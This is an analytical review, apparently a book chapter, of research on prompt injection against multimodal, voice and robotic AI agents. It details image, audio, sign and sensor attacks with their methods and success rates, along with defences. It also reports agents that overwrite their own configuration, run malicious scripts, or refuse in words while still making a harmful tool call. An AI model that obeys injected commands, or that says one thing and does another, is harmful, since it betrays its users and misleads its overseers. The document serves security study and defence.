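In 2024, optimised images looked dangerous for commercial models too. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) created 200 attack tasks in VisualWebArena, a test environment with a shopping site, a forum and a classified-ads site. The attacker was an ordinary seller or poster who could make imperceptible changes to one of their own images, covering less than 5% of the page's pixels. The goal might be to make the agent add an item to the cart or misstate a product's colour. Success rates reached 67%.

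That figure depended on a captioner, a small open model that the agent used to describe each picture in words for the main model, GPT-4V. The attacker had the captioner's weights and could make it write a misleading caption, which turned an image attack into a text attack. With GPT-4o as the main model, 92% of captions carried the attacker's text and the attack succeeded 31% of the time. The success rate was 19% when GPT-4o wrote the captions itself and 10% with no captions, so much of the danger came from the captioner.

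Wu and colleagues used only tasks that an agent could complete when not under attack, and started each run on the page with the altered image. The rates therefore don't account for the chance that an agent never sees the image.

They also tested two ways of giving an agent more computing time. In reflection, an evaluator model reviews the agent's attempt and may send it back for another. In tree search, the agent proposes several actions and a scoring model helps choose between them. When the added model received clean captions, the attack success rate fell from 31% to 25% with reflection and 26% with tree search. When the attacker's caption reached the added model as well as the agent, the rates rose above the original 31%, to 36% and 38%. On 200 tasks, that is about 10 and 14 extra successful attacks, so the exact size of the increases is uncertain. But an increase is plausible, because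 a model that checks the agent's work using the same poisoned caption may approve the wrong action or reject the right one.

### The 2026 retest

Chen and colleagues reran the image attack from the 2024 evaluation on six newer models. Its success rate was 0% on every model, even with no limit on how much each pixel could change.

The retest used harder tasks, however. The attacker had to make the model leak a private fact or produce an exact tool call, rather than misstate a colour. The retest also used the version of the attack for closed models, in which the attacker optimises the image on open models that match pictures with captions and relies on the effect carrying over. The most comparable 2024 figure is therefore the 10% for GPT-4o without captions, rather than 67%. An agent that still relies on an open captioner could remain vulnerable.

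Chen and colleagues then built a stronger version, optimising each image on three open vision-language models at once, but it also scored 0% everywhere. They suggest that the number of possible outputs may be the reason. A classifier with *K* labels has *K* possible answers, while a model with a vocabulary of *N* tokens has *N*^*L* possible replies of length *L*, or 10^100 for a 20-token reply from a vocabulary of 100,000. A pattern that makes one model produce an exact string is unlikely to make another produce the same string, since the two differ in how they split text into tokens and format a conversation.

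Optimised images may be able to mislead commercial models about what a picture shows even where they cannot force a tool call. BestHub's *How a Near‑Invisible Image Can Make GPT‑5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 Spread False Claims* summarises research in which small pixel changes led ChatGPT to approve ten images for social media that two explicit-content filters had flagged. This is a second-hand account of a few cases, and the result may not hold up.

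### Repeat-After-Me: asking for an output instead of a task

Chen and colleagues set four conditions that most earlier work had relaxed in some way:

- The user makes a specific request about the image.
- The attacker can change only the image.
- The attacker aims for a particular harmful act, rather than a confused or worse answer.
- The attacker has only black-box access to the model.

The tests used 100 questions about scanned documents from the DocVQA benchmark. In one version, the system message contained a synthetic user profile that the model was told not to reveal, and the attacker wanted one fact from it. In the other, the attacker wanted a specific tool call, though the model was told to use the tool only if the user's request required it. An attempt counted as a success only if the model called the right tool with exactly the right arguments in its native format. Saying it would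 make the call, or writing code for it, did not count.

Earlier approaches succeeded at most 18% of the time on the three commercial models. The best of them wrote the attacker's request into the image in plain language. Its success rate on tool calls was 0% on Claude Opus 4.7, 9% on GPT-5.5 and 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It never extracted a private fact from any of the three.

To follow a plain-language instruction in an image, the model has to read it, recognize it as an instruction, put it ahead of the user's typed request and work out the exact tool call. Repeat-After-Me avoids most of these steps by printing the desired output in the image and asking the model to start its reply with it. The model can then answer the user's question as well, so it doesn't have to choose between the two requests. If the attacker is after a secret they don't know, the image contains only the opening words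 of a sentence that would reveal it, and the model tends to complete the sentence.

An automated search improves the wording:

1. An attacker model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes 32 variants of the injected sentence.
2. The program prints each variant in one line at the top of the document and sends the image to the target model.
3. A judge model scores each reply from 1 to 10 for how close it came to the goal.
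4. The best variant becomes the starting point for the next round. The search stops when an attempt succeeds, or after 50 rounds.

The search also uses a library of phrasings that worked before. The following table shows how each part affected the success rate for tool calls.

| Model | Plain-language request (%) | Printed output (%) | Plus library (%) | Plus search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0 | 41 | 82 | 100 |
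| Qwen3.6-27B | 24 | 78 | 85 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 32 | 75 | 85 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1 | 29 | 51 | 85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 47 |

Printing the output raised the average success rate from 8.7% to 31.7% without any search, but most of that gain came from the open models and Gemini. On Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, persistence mattered far more than printing the output. Attacks seeking private facts succeeded more often than those seeking tool calls, with rates of 90% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 99% on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

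The 47% is the share of goals for which the search found at least one successful image in up to 1,600 tries, not the chance that a given malicious document will work. The attacker also knew the user's question and could query the model freely. Successful searches against Claude Opus 4.7 took a median of 17 rounds, or roughly 540 images.

An attacker who posts a document and waits has neither advantage. Chen and colleagues approximated this case by moving each optimised sentence to a different document with a different question. The success rate fell from 47% to 30% on GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 56% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Attacks developed on one model can also work on another. Images optimised on Claude Opus 4.7 worked on GPT-5.5 for 20% of goals and on Gemini for 39%.

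The position of the sentence also mattered. When it was in the centre of the page instead of at the top, the attack succeeded 18% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7 and never on GPT-5.5, but still 63% of the time on Gemini. Very small type reduced the success rate to 7% on Claude and 5% on GPT-5.5, so the attack works best on those two models when a person could easily see it.

Newer models may resist injection better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports results from a different benchmark, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. These figures don't separate images from text, and 15 attempts are far fewer than 1,600, so the results don't show how Opus 5 would fare against Repeat-After-Me.

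### Whether models treat text in images as data

The commercial models could read the plain-language instructions but rarely followed them. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may receive less training in following instructions in images than in text. A model might then treat printed words as part of a document rather than as a command. If so, it would be less likely to follow an instruction in an image than the same instruction in text, and images would not simply be the less secure channel.

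The same tendency could explain both this and the seemingly conflicting finding that models refuse harmful requests less often when part of the request is in an image. A model that treats a picture's contents as material to work on might ignore a command printed on a receipt, and might also fail to refuse when a user types a neutral request about harmful content in a picture. This explanation is only a conjecture.

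Any separation the models make between instructions and text in images is incomplete. Chen and colleagues added a system message telling the model to treat all text in images as data. The success rate of the existing attack images fell from 47% to 11% on Claude Opus 4.7 and from 85% to 14% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 47% to 36% on GPT-5.5. If the models had already treated the text purely as data, the message should have made little difference. The researchers did not optimise new images against the message, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

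The document experiment also has no text-only arm, so it cannot show whether text or images are the weaker channel. It placed every image in the user's turn, where a photographed receipt would normally go, but a screenshot or web image may arrive as a tool result. Chen and colleagues did not test images in tool results, but they expect the attack to be less effective there because developers train models to give tool results lower priority.

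### Text and image together against OpenClaw

Chen and colleagues compared text alone with text combined with an image in a simulation of OpenClaw. In the simulation, the owner connects the assistant to a public channel on Discord, a chat service, and the attacker is a stranger in the channel. OpenClaw's system message forbids the model to follow instructions in outside data, and the program puts further warnings around each stranger's message.

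The attacker wants the agent to overwrite one of its own configuration files. OpenClaw loads these files into the system message every time it starts, so a sentence written there moves from the least trusted part of the context to the most trusted. That sentence might, for example, pre-approve commands from a certain web domain. An attack counted as a success only if the model produced the exact tool call and nothing else, since any other message in the channel might alert someone.

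| Model | Text only (%) | Text and image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 100 |

The text-only attack used fake conversation turns to make it look as if the stranger's message had ended and the owner was now speaking. An automated search refined these turns over 1,600 steps. The combined attack kept a simple text of this kind fixed and optimised an accompanying image.

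The results show that a defence that stops text attacks may fail once the attacker can add an image, but not that the image channel is weaker in itself. The combined attack used the Repeat-After-Me approach in the image, whereas the text-only attack began from a different strategy, so the wording changed along with the channel. There was also no image-only condition, so the attack may have needed both the text to overcome the warnings and the image to supply the tool call.

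The researchers then sent one of the images and a text message to a real OpenClaw agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent changed its configuration file and, after a follow-up message, downloaded and ran a malicious script. This was a single demonstration, but it confirms that the attack can work outside simulation.

### From model output to executed action

An attack can produce a correctly formatted tool call and still fail. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked attacks on computer-use agents at three stages: whether the model wrote the attacker's command, whether the program recognised it as an action, and whether the system changed as the attacker intended, for example with a private key copied or a service stopped.

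The researchers placed optimised patches of 700 by 500 pixels on two kinds of web page that they controlled. They tested 600 cases, combining 15 malicious goals, two page types, four harmless user tasks and five open models. The model wrote the command in 84.5% of cases, the program accepted it in 47.0%, and the system changed in 20.3%.

| Model | Command written (%) | Action accepted (%) | System changed (%) |
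|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8 | 43.3 | 14.2 |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2 | 50.0 | 6.7 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |

A test based only on the text would rank UI-TARS as the most vulnerable model, yet the attack never changed its system. UI-TARS clicked in the wrong places or repeated actions, Aguvis often produced malformed commands, and EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page instead of acting. These agents avoided harm largely because they were unreliable. That is not a dependable safeguard, because a more capable agent might carry out the same command. Qwen3.5-4B alone accounts for 67 of the attack's 122 complete successes.

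Some of the first drop may be due to the browser rather than the program's parser. Liu and colleagues describe the first stage as an offline measurement and the later ones as online, where the browser's cropping and compression can disturb the pattern. The choice of tasks, however, probably helped the attack. All four harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal, which probably made it easier to insert a malicious command.

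The attacker also needs a great deal of control. Liu and colleagues trained each patch on the same model they then attacked, for a fixed position on the page. In a separate check, a patch produced the command in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position and in none of 96 attempts at eight nearby positions, so a small change to the page's layout could defeat the patch.

When the attack works, the user may not notice. In one run, the agent opened a terminal, copied the target file to the attacker's directory and then went back to the software installation the user had asked for.

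## Attacks through sound and physical sensors

A microphone picks up any sound near it, and a robot's camera records any light that enters the lens. An attacker may therefore be able to reach an agent from across a room, without sending it a file or waiting for it to open a web page.

### What a text filter can check in speech

Older voice agents transcribe speech before the language model reads it. Newer models take the audio directly, because transcription loses acoustic information and adds delay (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*).

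When a speech recogniser transcribes audio before it reaches the model, a text filter can check every word the model receives. But if a stranger near the office assistant's microphone adds a second payee, the transcript may look like an ordinary request for two payments.

When a model takes audio directly, there is no transcript for a text filter to check. A developer can run a speech recogniser alongside the model, but the filter then checks the recogniser's transcript, which may differ from how the model interpreted the audio.

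Live speech also creates a problem of authority, because a stranger's voice enters the same microphone as the user's and is placed under the same user marker. Text from a web page at least arrives under a tool marker, even if models handle that marker poorly.

### Mixing a command into someone else's speech

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, studied an attacker within earshot who plays a command while the user is talking to an agent. This attacker has no access to the model, can't control what the user says and doesn't need exact timing. The microphone receives the sum of two signals:

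*y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + λ · *a*(*t*)

Here *x* is the user's speech, *a* is the disguised command and λ sets its loudness. The attacker can disguise the command in three ways.

One is to move it above the range of human hearing. DolphinAttack, a technique from 2017, uses the command *s* to vary the strength of an ultrasonic tone of frequency *f*:

*a*(*t*) = [1 + *m* · *s*(*t*)] · cos(2π*ft*)

where *m* sets how strongly the tone varies. People hear nothing, but a microphone is slightly non-linear, so its output includes a small term proportional to the square of its input. Squaring the signal and dropping the part that stays ultrasonic leaves

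½[1 + *m* · *s*(*t*)]² = ½ + *m* · *s*(*t*) + ½*m*² · *s*(*t*)²

The middle term is the original command, now at audible frequencies inside the microphone's circuit.

The attacker can also distort the command until it resembles background noise, or leave it as clear speech that the user is unlikely to understand, for example in a foreign language. In all three cases, Liu and colleagues evened out the command's loudness so that the user's voice would not drown it out, and opened it with a phrase that imitates a notice of a new task.

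Their benchmark has 8 scenarios, from smart homes to personal finance, and 10 attack patterns. They tested 11 agents with simulated tools, and another model helped judge whether each agent followed the attacker. The last column of the table gives the success rate after they added a defence.

| Attack | What a person hears | All 11 agents (%) | Gemini 3 Pro (%) | All 11, with defence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
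| DolphinAttack | Nothing | 81.55 | 92.0 | 33.95 |
| Pulse | Short bursts of sound | 75.50 | 91.0 | 25.09 |
| Foreign language | Speech they may not understand | 72.36 | 90.5 | 29.00 |
| High frequency | Nothing | 70.55 | 86.5 | 2.32 |
| Dialect | Speech they may not understand | 56.18 | 70.5 | 18.82 |
| Noise texture | Background noise | 48.95 | 74.0 | 6.18 |
| Changed speed | Speech that is hard to follow | 42.32 | 78.5 | 20.36 |
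| Spectral scramble | Garbled sound | 32.95 | 66.0 | 2.32 |
| Spectral inversion | Garbled sound | 7.59 | 26.0 | 0.68 |
| Whisper | A whisper | 5.77 | 16.0 | 0.55 |
| Average | | 49.37 | 69.10 | 13.93 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average of the 11 agents, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 26.95%. But without an attack, Flash-Lite carried out only 42% of users' requests, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so some of Flash-Lite's apparent resistance was probably a failure to understand speech. Agents that understand speech better may be both more useful and easier to attack.

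The researchers generated both voices, mixed them digitally and gave the files to the models, so the 69.10% figure does not measure attacks in a real room. Because no microphone was used, the result for DolphinAttack presumably depends on how well they simulated one.

The attacks also interfered with the users' own requests, of which Gemini 3 Pro completed only 41% under attack. A user who heard nothing odd might still notice that the agent had not done what they asked.

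### Tests with real loudspeakers

In separate physical tests by Liu and colleagues, with the loudspeaker half a metre from the device, average success fell from 69% directly in front of it to 28% at right angles. They also tried foreign-language commands on three models at 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, and 10 of the 12 combinations succeeded. Ultrasonic attacks weakened more with distance because they depend heavily on how much of the signal reaches the microphone.

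Twenty volunteers from the researchers' laboratory then spoke to a Doubao AI phone without knowing when an attack would come. Ultrasonic commands succeeded about 60% of the time, and the volunteers rarely noticed them, though they often noticed pulses. When the attack used dialects, they might hear a voice but not understand the command.

In one demonstration, the phone's assistant shared the user's live location with the attacker by text message. These tests show that the attack can work through the air on a commercial product, but they covered only one phone, one fixed user request and a small group of people aged 20 to 40. The ultrasonic version also requires a signal generator, an amplifier and a special loudspeaker.

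### Separating the voices again

The defence in the table, Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification (CADV), works on the sound before it reaches the agent:

1. A separation model splits the recording into the main voice and a second track. The check continues only if the second track is loud enough relative to the first.
2. Another network turns each track into a vector that represents the speaker's voice. The program computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖). A low value suggests two different speakers.
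3. A recogniser transcribes the second track. The program checks that the words are long enough to mean something and are not just laughter or an interjection.

CADV blocks the request only if all three checks point to a second speaker. It doesn't need a stored sample of the user's voice, so it can protect a device that several people share.

Liu and colleagues report best-case detection of 96%. The defence nearly eliminated high-frequency attacks, but DolphinAttack still succeeded about a third of the time. Two prompt-only defences did less well than CADV on the one model where the researchers compared them.

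CADV's false alarm rate depends on the surroundings. With recorded noise from a station, a street, a bus and a park, it blocked at most 1.5% of harmless requests. The rate was 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a meeting room. Much of this difference comes from the third check, which tests for meaningful speech from a second voice rather than for a command to the agent, so ordinary conversation nearby can trigger it.

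The agent could ask the user to confirm a suspicious request instead of blocking it. Confirmation on a screen would be safer than a spoken yes, which an attacker could also play. CADV is likely to miss a recording or a good clone of the user's own voice, because its second check depends on the attacker's voice being different from the user's. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but did not test such an attack.

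### Recordings that work whatever the user asks

An attacker can also tamper with a recording before the user gives it to an agent. Suppose a supplier sends the office assistant's user a recorded meeting. The supplier controls the recording but doesn't know whether the user will ask the assistant for a summary, a translation or a list of deadlines.

Chen and colleagues built AudioHijack for this case. Like the optimised images described earlier, it uses the model's gradients to push the reply towards a target, such as a tool call. It looks for an altered recording *x̂* that minimises

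average over requests of *L*(*x̂*, request) + α · ‖*x̂* − *x* ∗ *k*‖ + β · max(κ − *W*, 0)

- *L* measures how unlikely the model is to produce the target reply. Averaging it over many sample requests makes the attack less dependent on any one of them.
- *x* ∗ *k* is the original recording with a natural echo added. The second term keeps the altered recording close to it, so the changes resemble the acoustics of a room instead of hiss.
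- *W* is the share of the model's attention that goes to the recording. The third term adds a penalty when that share falls below κ.

This attack does not require a spoken command. A speech recogniser might transcribe only the original meeting, leaving a text filter with nothing to detect, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

The attacks on 13 open models used 15-second recordings, each optimised on 100 requests and tested on 100 others. Average success rates were 84 to 94% for aims such as spreading a false claim or refusing the user's request, and 79 to 96% for unauthorised tool calls on the three models that can use tools. Recordings optimised on a single request succeeded on only 18 to 65% of new requests.

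Voxtral-Mini, a small model, often asked the user to confirm before it sent an email. This lowered the success rate to 59% for attacks that tried to make it read the user's calendar and email the contents.

The attacker needs the weights of the target model or a close relative. Chen and colleagues optimised recordings on open models and sent them to three commercial voice agents. The recordings triggered unauthorised tool calls 58% of the time on Microsoft's agent, and 65% and 41% of the time on Mistral's two agents. These rates somewhat overstate the attack's success because the researchers sent only recordings that had already worked on the open models. The commercial agents were also versions or relatives of those models, so the results provide little evidence about agents built on unrelated closed models.

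The success rate also depended on the length of the recording and how much of it was altered. When the researchers altered only 15 seconds, the success rate fell from 97% in a one-minute clip to 58% in a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute clip raised it to 89%.

Chen and colleagues call the changes "imperceptible" in their paper's title based on acoustic measurements, without testing human listeners. They also compared the altered recordings with versions that already had an echo, not with the untouched originals, so a listener might notice the echo, though most people would have no reason to suspect it. They sent the files straight to the models and report no test through a loudspeaker, which could disturb the finely tuned changes.

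The tested defences were mostly weak. A warning with examples in the prompt lowered the attack success rate by less than 7 percentage points for most aims. Asking the model to check its own reply caught 28% of attacks. A detector that looked for unusual attention to the recording caught 93%, but only 69% once the attacker reduced the model's attention to the recording. That change lowered the attack success rate by at most 10 percentage points.

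The two audio studies show that a text filter can miss successful attacks made through audio. Neither study tested the same commands as text, so they can't show that audio is more vulnerable than text.

### When a robot obeys a sign

Robots can also take instructions from the scene around them. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys 58 attack studies and distinguishes signs that a robot reads correctly but should not obey from attacks that corrupt what it perceives. If a robot leaves its task because a printed note says to, its camera and text recognition may both have worked perfectly. The attack succeeds because the model treats the note as a command, so a better camera would not prevent it.

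A robot should slow down for a sign that warns of a wet floor, so it can't ignore all signs. It needs a rule for what a sign may change. For example, the rule might let a warning make the robot more careful but never give it a new goal.

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026) studies how real-world objects can carry this attack to robots controlled by vision-language models. It therefore addresses conditions that tests with typed text leave out, such as distance, viewing angle and lighting.

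*When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) examines what happens after a robot has read a sign. The experiments took place in a simulated kitchen and used LLaMAR, a system in which a language model plans for several robots at once. The robots had ordinary tasks, such as putting food in the fridge. The attacker wanted them either to break a mug and an egg or to put a knife in a microwave and close the door.

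The researchers tried five kinds of wording, including a plain command, a claim of authority and a false notice that the items were contaminated. They put the words either in the task or among one robot's observations, as if the robot had read a sign. A separate program checked the simulator's state, so the results did not depend on the language model's own report of success.

Both routes could make the robots take the actions the attacker wanted and disrupt their work. An instruction given to one robot could also affect its teammates, because LLaMAR by default puts every robot's observations into a single request to the language model, which then chooses an action for each robot. Giving each robot its own request reduced the attacker's success but did not eliminate it.

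All of these experiments took place in simulation, with GPT-4o-mini as the planner. Each attack condition had only five runs, so one different outcome changes the success rate by 20 percentage points. Nagaraja and colleagues inserted the sign's words directly instead of using a camera and text recognition, so they describe their success rates as an upper bound.

### Patches that distort perception

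An adversarial patch is a pattern that an attacker optimises, prints and places in a camera's view. The camera records it accurately, but the model misjudges the scene, for example by mistaking one object for another. The patch need not contain words, so a rule about which signs to obey would not help.

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes several studies of such weaknesses in vision-language-action models, including VLA-Fool, which examines how well these models withstand attacks across modalities. Half of the survey's 58 studies involve perception or sensors, but this reflects researchers' interest, not how often such attacks happen. Liu and colleagues also note that real-world tests lag behind digital ones.

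A patch has to keep working as the robot moves and the lighting changes, but a small error can grow. If a patch makes an arm reach slightly to the left, the view from its wrist camera changes, which affects the next movement. A test that measures only the first wrong prediction can therefore miss much of the damage.

### Eight attacks on a robot's sensors

An attacker can also disturb the sensor itself, so that the robot receives an image or sound that does not match the scene. Lu, Chen and colleagues tested six such attacks on cameras and two on microphones in *Phantom Menace* (AAAI 2026). The attacker knows nothing about the model but must be able to aim light, ultrasound or electromagnetic waves at the robot.

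The researchers recorded or reconstructed the effect of each attack and added it to a simulator. They tested four vision-language-action models on four sets of tasks, then tried the attack settings on a real robot arm. The table shows how often two of the models completed their tasks. The simulation figures are averages over the four sets, with each camera attack at its strongest setting.

| Attack | Effect on the sensor | OpenVLA, simulated (%) | OpenVLA, real arm | π0, simulated (%) | π0, real arm |
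|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 76.5 | 5/10 | 94.2 | 10/10 |
| Laser blinding | Saturates the image sensor | 0.0 | 0/10 | 52.8 | 0/10 |
| Light projection | Adds a false image | 39.3 | 0/10 | 91.2 | 1/10 |
| Laser colour strips | Adds bands, because the sensor reads the image row by row | 5.9 | 0/10 | 76.1 | 3/10 |
| Electromagnetic colour strips | Corrupts rows as they leave the camera | 46.3 | 0/10 | 93.2 | 6/10 |
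| Electromagnetic truncation | Joins parts of different frames | 2.2 | 0/10 | 76.2 | 0/10 |
| Ultrasonic blur | Makes the stabiliser correct for movement that did not occur | 0.0 | 0/10 | 61.4 | 1/10 |
| Voice blocking | Drowns the command in inaudible noise | 0.1 | 0/10 | 18.5 | 0/10 |
| Voice spoofing | Adds a command by laser or ultrasound | 46.8 | 3/10 | 78.3 | 9/10 |

Results from the simulation and the real arm agreed strongly for OpenVLA but not for π0, although Lu and colleagues see strong agreement for both. Under electromagnetic truncation, for example, π0 completed 76% of simulated tasks and none of ten real ones. Chance can't explain this gap, since even a true success rate of 26% would produce ten failures in a row only about 5% of the time. The simulated attacks may have been too mild, or the models may have been more fragile on the real arm, where the researchers had trained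 them on only one hour of demonstrations.

Across all four models, the real arm succeeded in 12 of 240 attempts during camera attacks, compared with 33 of 40 without an attack. When attacked, it dropped objects, hit things, picked up the wrong item or moved erratically. However, the experiment tested only one arm on one block-moving task, and the attacker only had to make the robot fail. Steering it towards a particular harmful action would be much harder with a blinding laser.

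Unlike the other attacks, voice spoofing let the attacker choose the outcome. The attacker used a false command to tell the robot to ignore its instruction and stay still. On the real robot arm, a recogniser transcribed all speech, so this attack worked even though a text filter could have checked the words.

OpenVLA-OFT, a successor to OpenVLA, followed language most closely and was the most affected by the attack. It completed 7% of the tasks in one simulated set, none in the other three sets and none of the ten real tasks. Lu and colleagues suggest that π0 resisted the attack because it had memorised which actions suit which scene. If so, π0 was not detecting that the command was false, and it might also ignore a real order to stop.

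Training on attacked images helped in simulation. Under medium-strength ultrasonic blur, OpenVLA's success on one set of tasks rose from 0.2% to 56.8%. The training helped much less with truncated images, where success on another set of tasks rose from 0.6% to 3.4%. The researchers trained and tested on the same six kinds of camera attack, so the gains may not extend to a new kind.

### Why a sensor reading carries no proof of origin

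A sensor measures a quantity, such as the brightness at a point or air pressure. If an attacker adds to that quantity, the sensor measures the total. A reading of 7 could come from 7 units of daylight, or from 5 units of daylight and 2 from a laser.

Distance sensors have the same weakness. A lidar sends out a pulse of light and times its return. If the pulse comes back after time *t*, the object is at distance *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. A return after 100 nanoseconds means the object is about 15 metres away. If an attacker's laser sends a matching pulse that arrives after 40 nanoseconds, the lidar records an object at 6 metres. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied systems, explains that attackers can use timed pulses to invent obstacles, change their apparent position or hide them.

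A digital signature would solve only part of the problem. If a camera signs each image, the robot can tell whether the data changed afterwards. This could reveal electromagnetic interference on the cable, but would not restore the lost picture. If a projector altered the light before it reached the lens, the camera would still sign the resulting image.

### What a second sensor can do

A robot can check its sensors against each other. If the camera shows a clear path while the lidar detects an obstacle, at least one of them is wrong. This check works best when the sensors rely on different physical effects, so that one attack can't mislead both in the same way.

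The usual calculation of how much redundant sensors help does not apply to attacks, because it assumes that sensors fail independently. Under that assumption, two sensors that each fail 1% of the time both fail 0.01% of the time, but an attacker who can blind one camera may well be able to blind its neighbour too. In Lu and colleagues' simulation, the three models that use several cameras withstood most camera attacks far better than OpenVLA, but on the real arm they mostly failed as well.

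A disagreement between two sensors also doesn't show which one is right. A third sensor can break the tie, provided the attacker has not interfered with two of the three. Otherwise the robot has to slow down or stop, which lets an attacker halt it at will. Stopping is reasonable for a factory arm but may be dangerous for a vehicle in fast traffic.

### Limits on movement

Engineers can also limit what a robot does, regardless of its model's output. Feng and colleagues point out that text guardrails do not check whether a movement is safe. A harmless-sounding instruction can still make a robot arm hit a person.

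Robotics has long had standards for this problem. ISO 10218 covers the safety of industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066 sets limits on force and pressure for robots that work near people. A separate controller can enforce such limits and stop the robot without input from the language model.

For example, a controller can keep an arm slow enough to stop before it reaches a barrier. If the arm can brake at a rate *b* and the barrier is at distance *d*, the speed *v* must satisfy

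*v* ≤ √(2*bd*)

If the arm brakes at 2 metres per second squared and is 0.25 metres from a barrier, its speed limit is 1 metre per second. The controller should measure the arm's position with sensors in its joints, because if it relies on the same camera as the model, an attack on the camera may defeat both.

Such limits reduce the harm from a robot's collisions but don't prevent it from doing the wrong task. An arm could drop a glass without exceeding any limit on force, or put a knife in a microwave slowly and gently enough to stay within every limit. To prevent this, the system would have to check each action against the user's request.

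## When a model refuses in words and still calls the tool

The first safeguard on an agent's actions is the model itself, which can decline to generate a harmful tool call. Developers often judge this safeguard by how reliably the model refuses in writing, but an agent can write a refusal after it has already called the tool.

### Why a written refusal need not stop a call

In its simplest form, refusal training makes a written refusal *r* to a harmful request *x* more likely:

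minimise −log *p*(*r* | *x*)

In an agent, the context also contains the tool definitions *D*, and the model can generate a tool call *c*. Safety then depends on *p*(*c* | *x*, *D*), which this training does not directly target. The training may still help, because the model uses the same weights in both contexts, but this is not guaranteed. One turn can also contain both text and a tool call, so a model that always refuses in words can still make the call.

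A harmful call may also look nothing like the harmful sentences in the training examples. If the office assistant looks up staff records with the argument "all", the call contains no offensive words, and whether it is acceptable depends on who asked and why.

The problem is worse because an agent usually calls its tools before it writes its answer. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant for a colleague's bank details. The assistant may fetch the records, recognise that it shouldn't share them and refuse, but by then the search has already run. If the tool had sent a payment instead, the refusal would have come too late to stop it.

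### Jailbreaks through function calls

An early attack hid the harmful request in a function's definition. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Function Calling*, defined a function that appeared to need a long text as its argument, and the model wrote the harmful answer as that text. They also used a developer setting that forces the model to call a chosen function, so it could not decline the call.

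Across six models, the attack succeeded on 58 to 98% of 50 harmful requests with one attempt each, and on 86 to 100% with up to five. The researchers then tried two variations: moving the same text into an ordinary chat message, and letting the model decide whether to call the function.

| Model | Forced call (%) | Same text in chat (%) | Optional call (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 12 | 2 |
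| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98 | 0 | 34 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86 | 4 | 32 |

Wu and colleagues take the attack's lower success rate in chat as evidence that models have had less safety training for function calls. But the chat version also removed the forced call, so the last two columns give a fairer comparison. That comparison supports their explanation for Claude and Gemini, but the attack on GPT-4o depended almost entirely on forcing the call.

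These models are now old, and users of a finished product normally can't change the setting that forces a function call. The attack also still produced only harmful text, which the model wrote into an argument of the function call. Adding a warning to the function's description reduced the attack's success rate to 0% on all three models in the table, but the researchers tested the warning only against the unchanged attack.

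### Browser agents and AgentHarm

In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 harmful tasks for a browser agent, such as sending a fraudulent email, and paired each with a similar chat request. Most of the tasks ran on imitation websites. When asked directly, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the requests in chat and 74% of the tasks as a browser agent.

The study's best-known figure is that the GPT-4o agent pursued 98 of the 100 tasks, but it did so only after people rewrote the requests it had refused at first. The rise from 12% to 74% is a better measure of the browser's effect, because the 98 is not a count of requests that GPT-4o had refused in chat. When asked directly, the agents built on o1-preview, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 attempted far fewer of the tasks, between 10 and 13%.

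When Kumar and colleagues gave the chat models imitation tools, the models refused about as often as before, so the presence of tools alone does not explain why browser agents refused less. Putting a web page of about 25,000 tokens in front of the request made only Gemini refuse less often. The researchers suspect that refusal training had not covered the combination of long contexts and tool use found in real agents. The browser tasks also contained details that the chat requests lacked, which may explain part of the gap. In some runs, the agent wrote that it could not help and then carried on with the task.

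In AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious multi-step tasks by Andriushchenko and colleagues, agents also often complied without any jailbreak. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports a harm score of 82.2% for Mistral Large 2 when it was asked directly. AgentHarm scores refusals and completed harm separately, so the scores don't show how often both occur in the same run. If a model refuses in half its runs and does harm in half, these could be the same runs or entirely different ones.

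### The GAP benchmark

*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often models refuse in words and still call the tool. In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models as assistants in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each assistant had four or five mock tools, which returned invented records with planted personal details.

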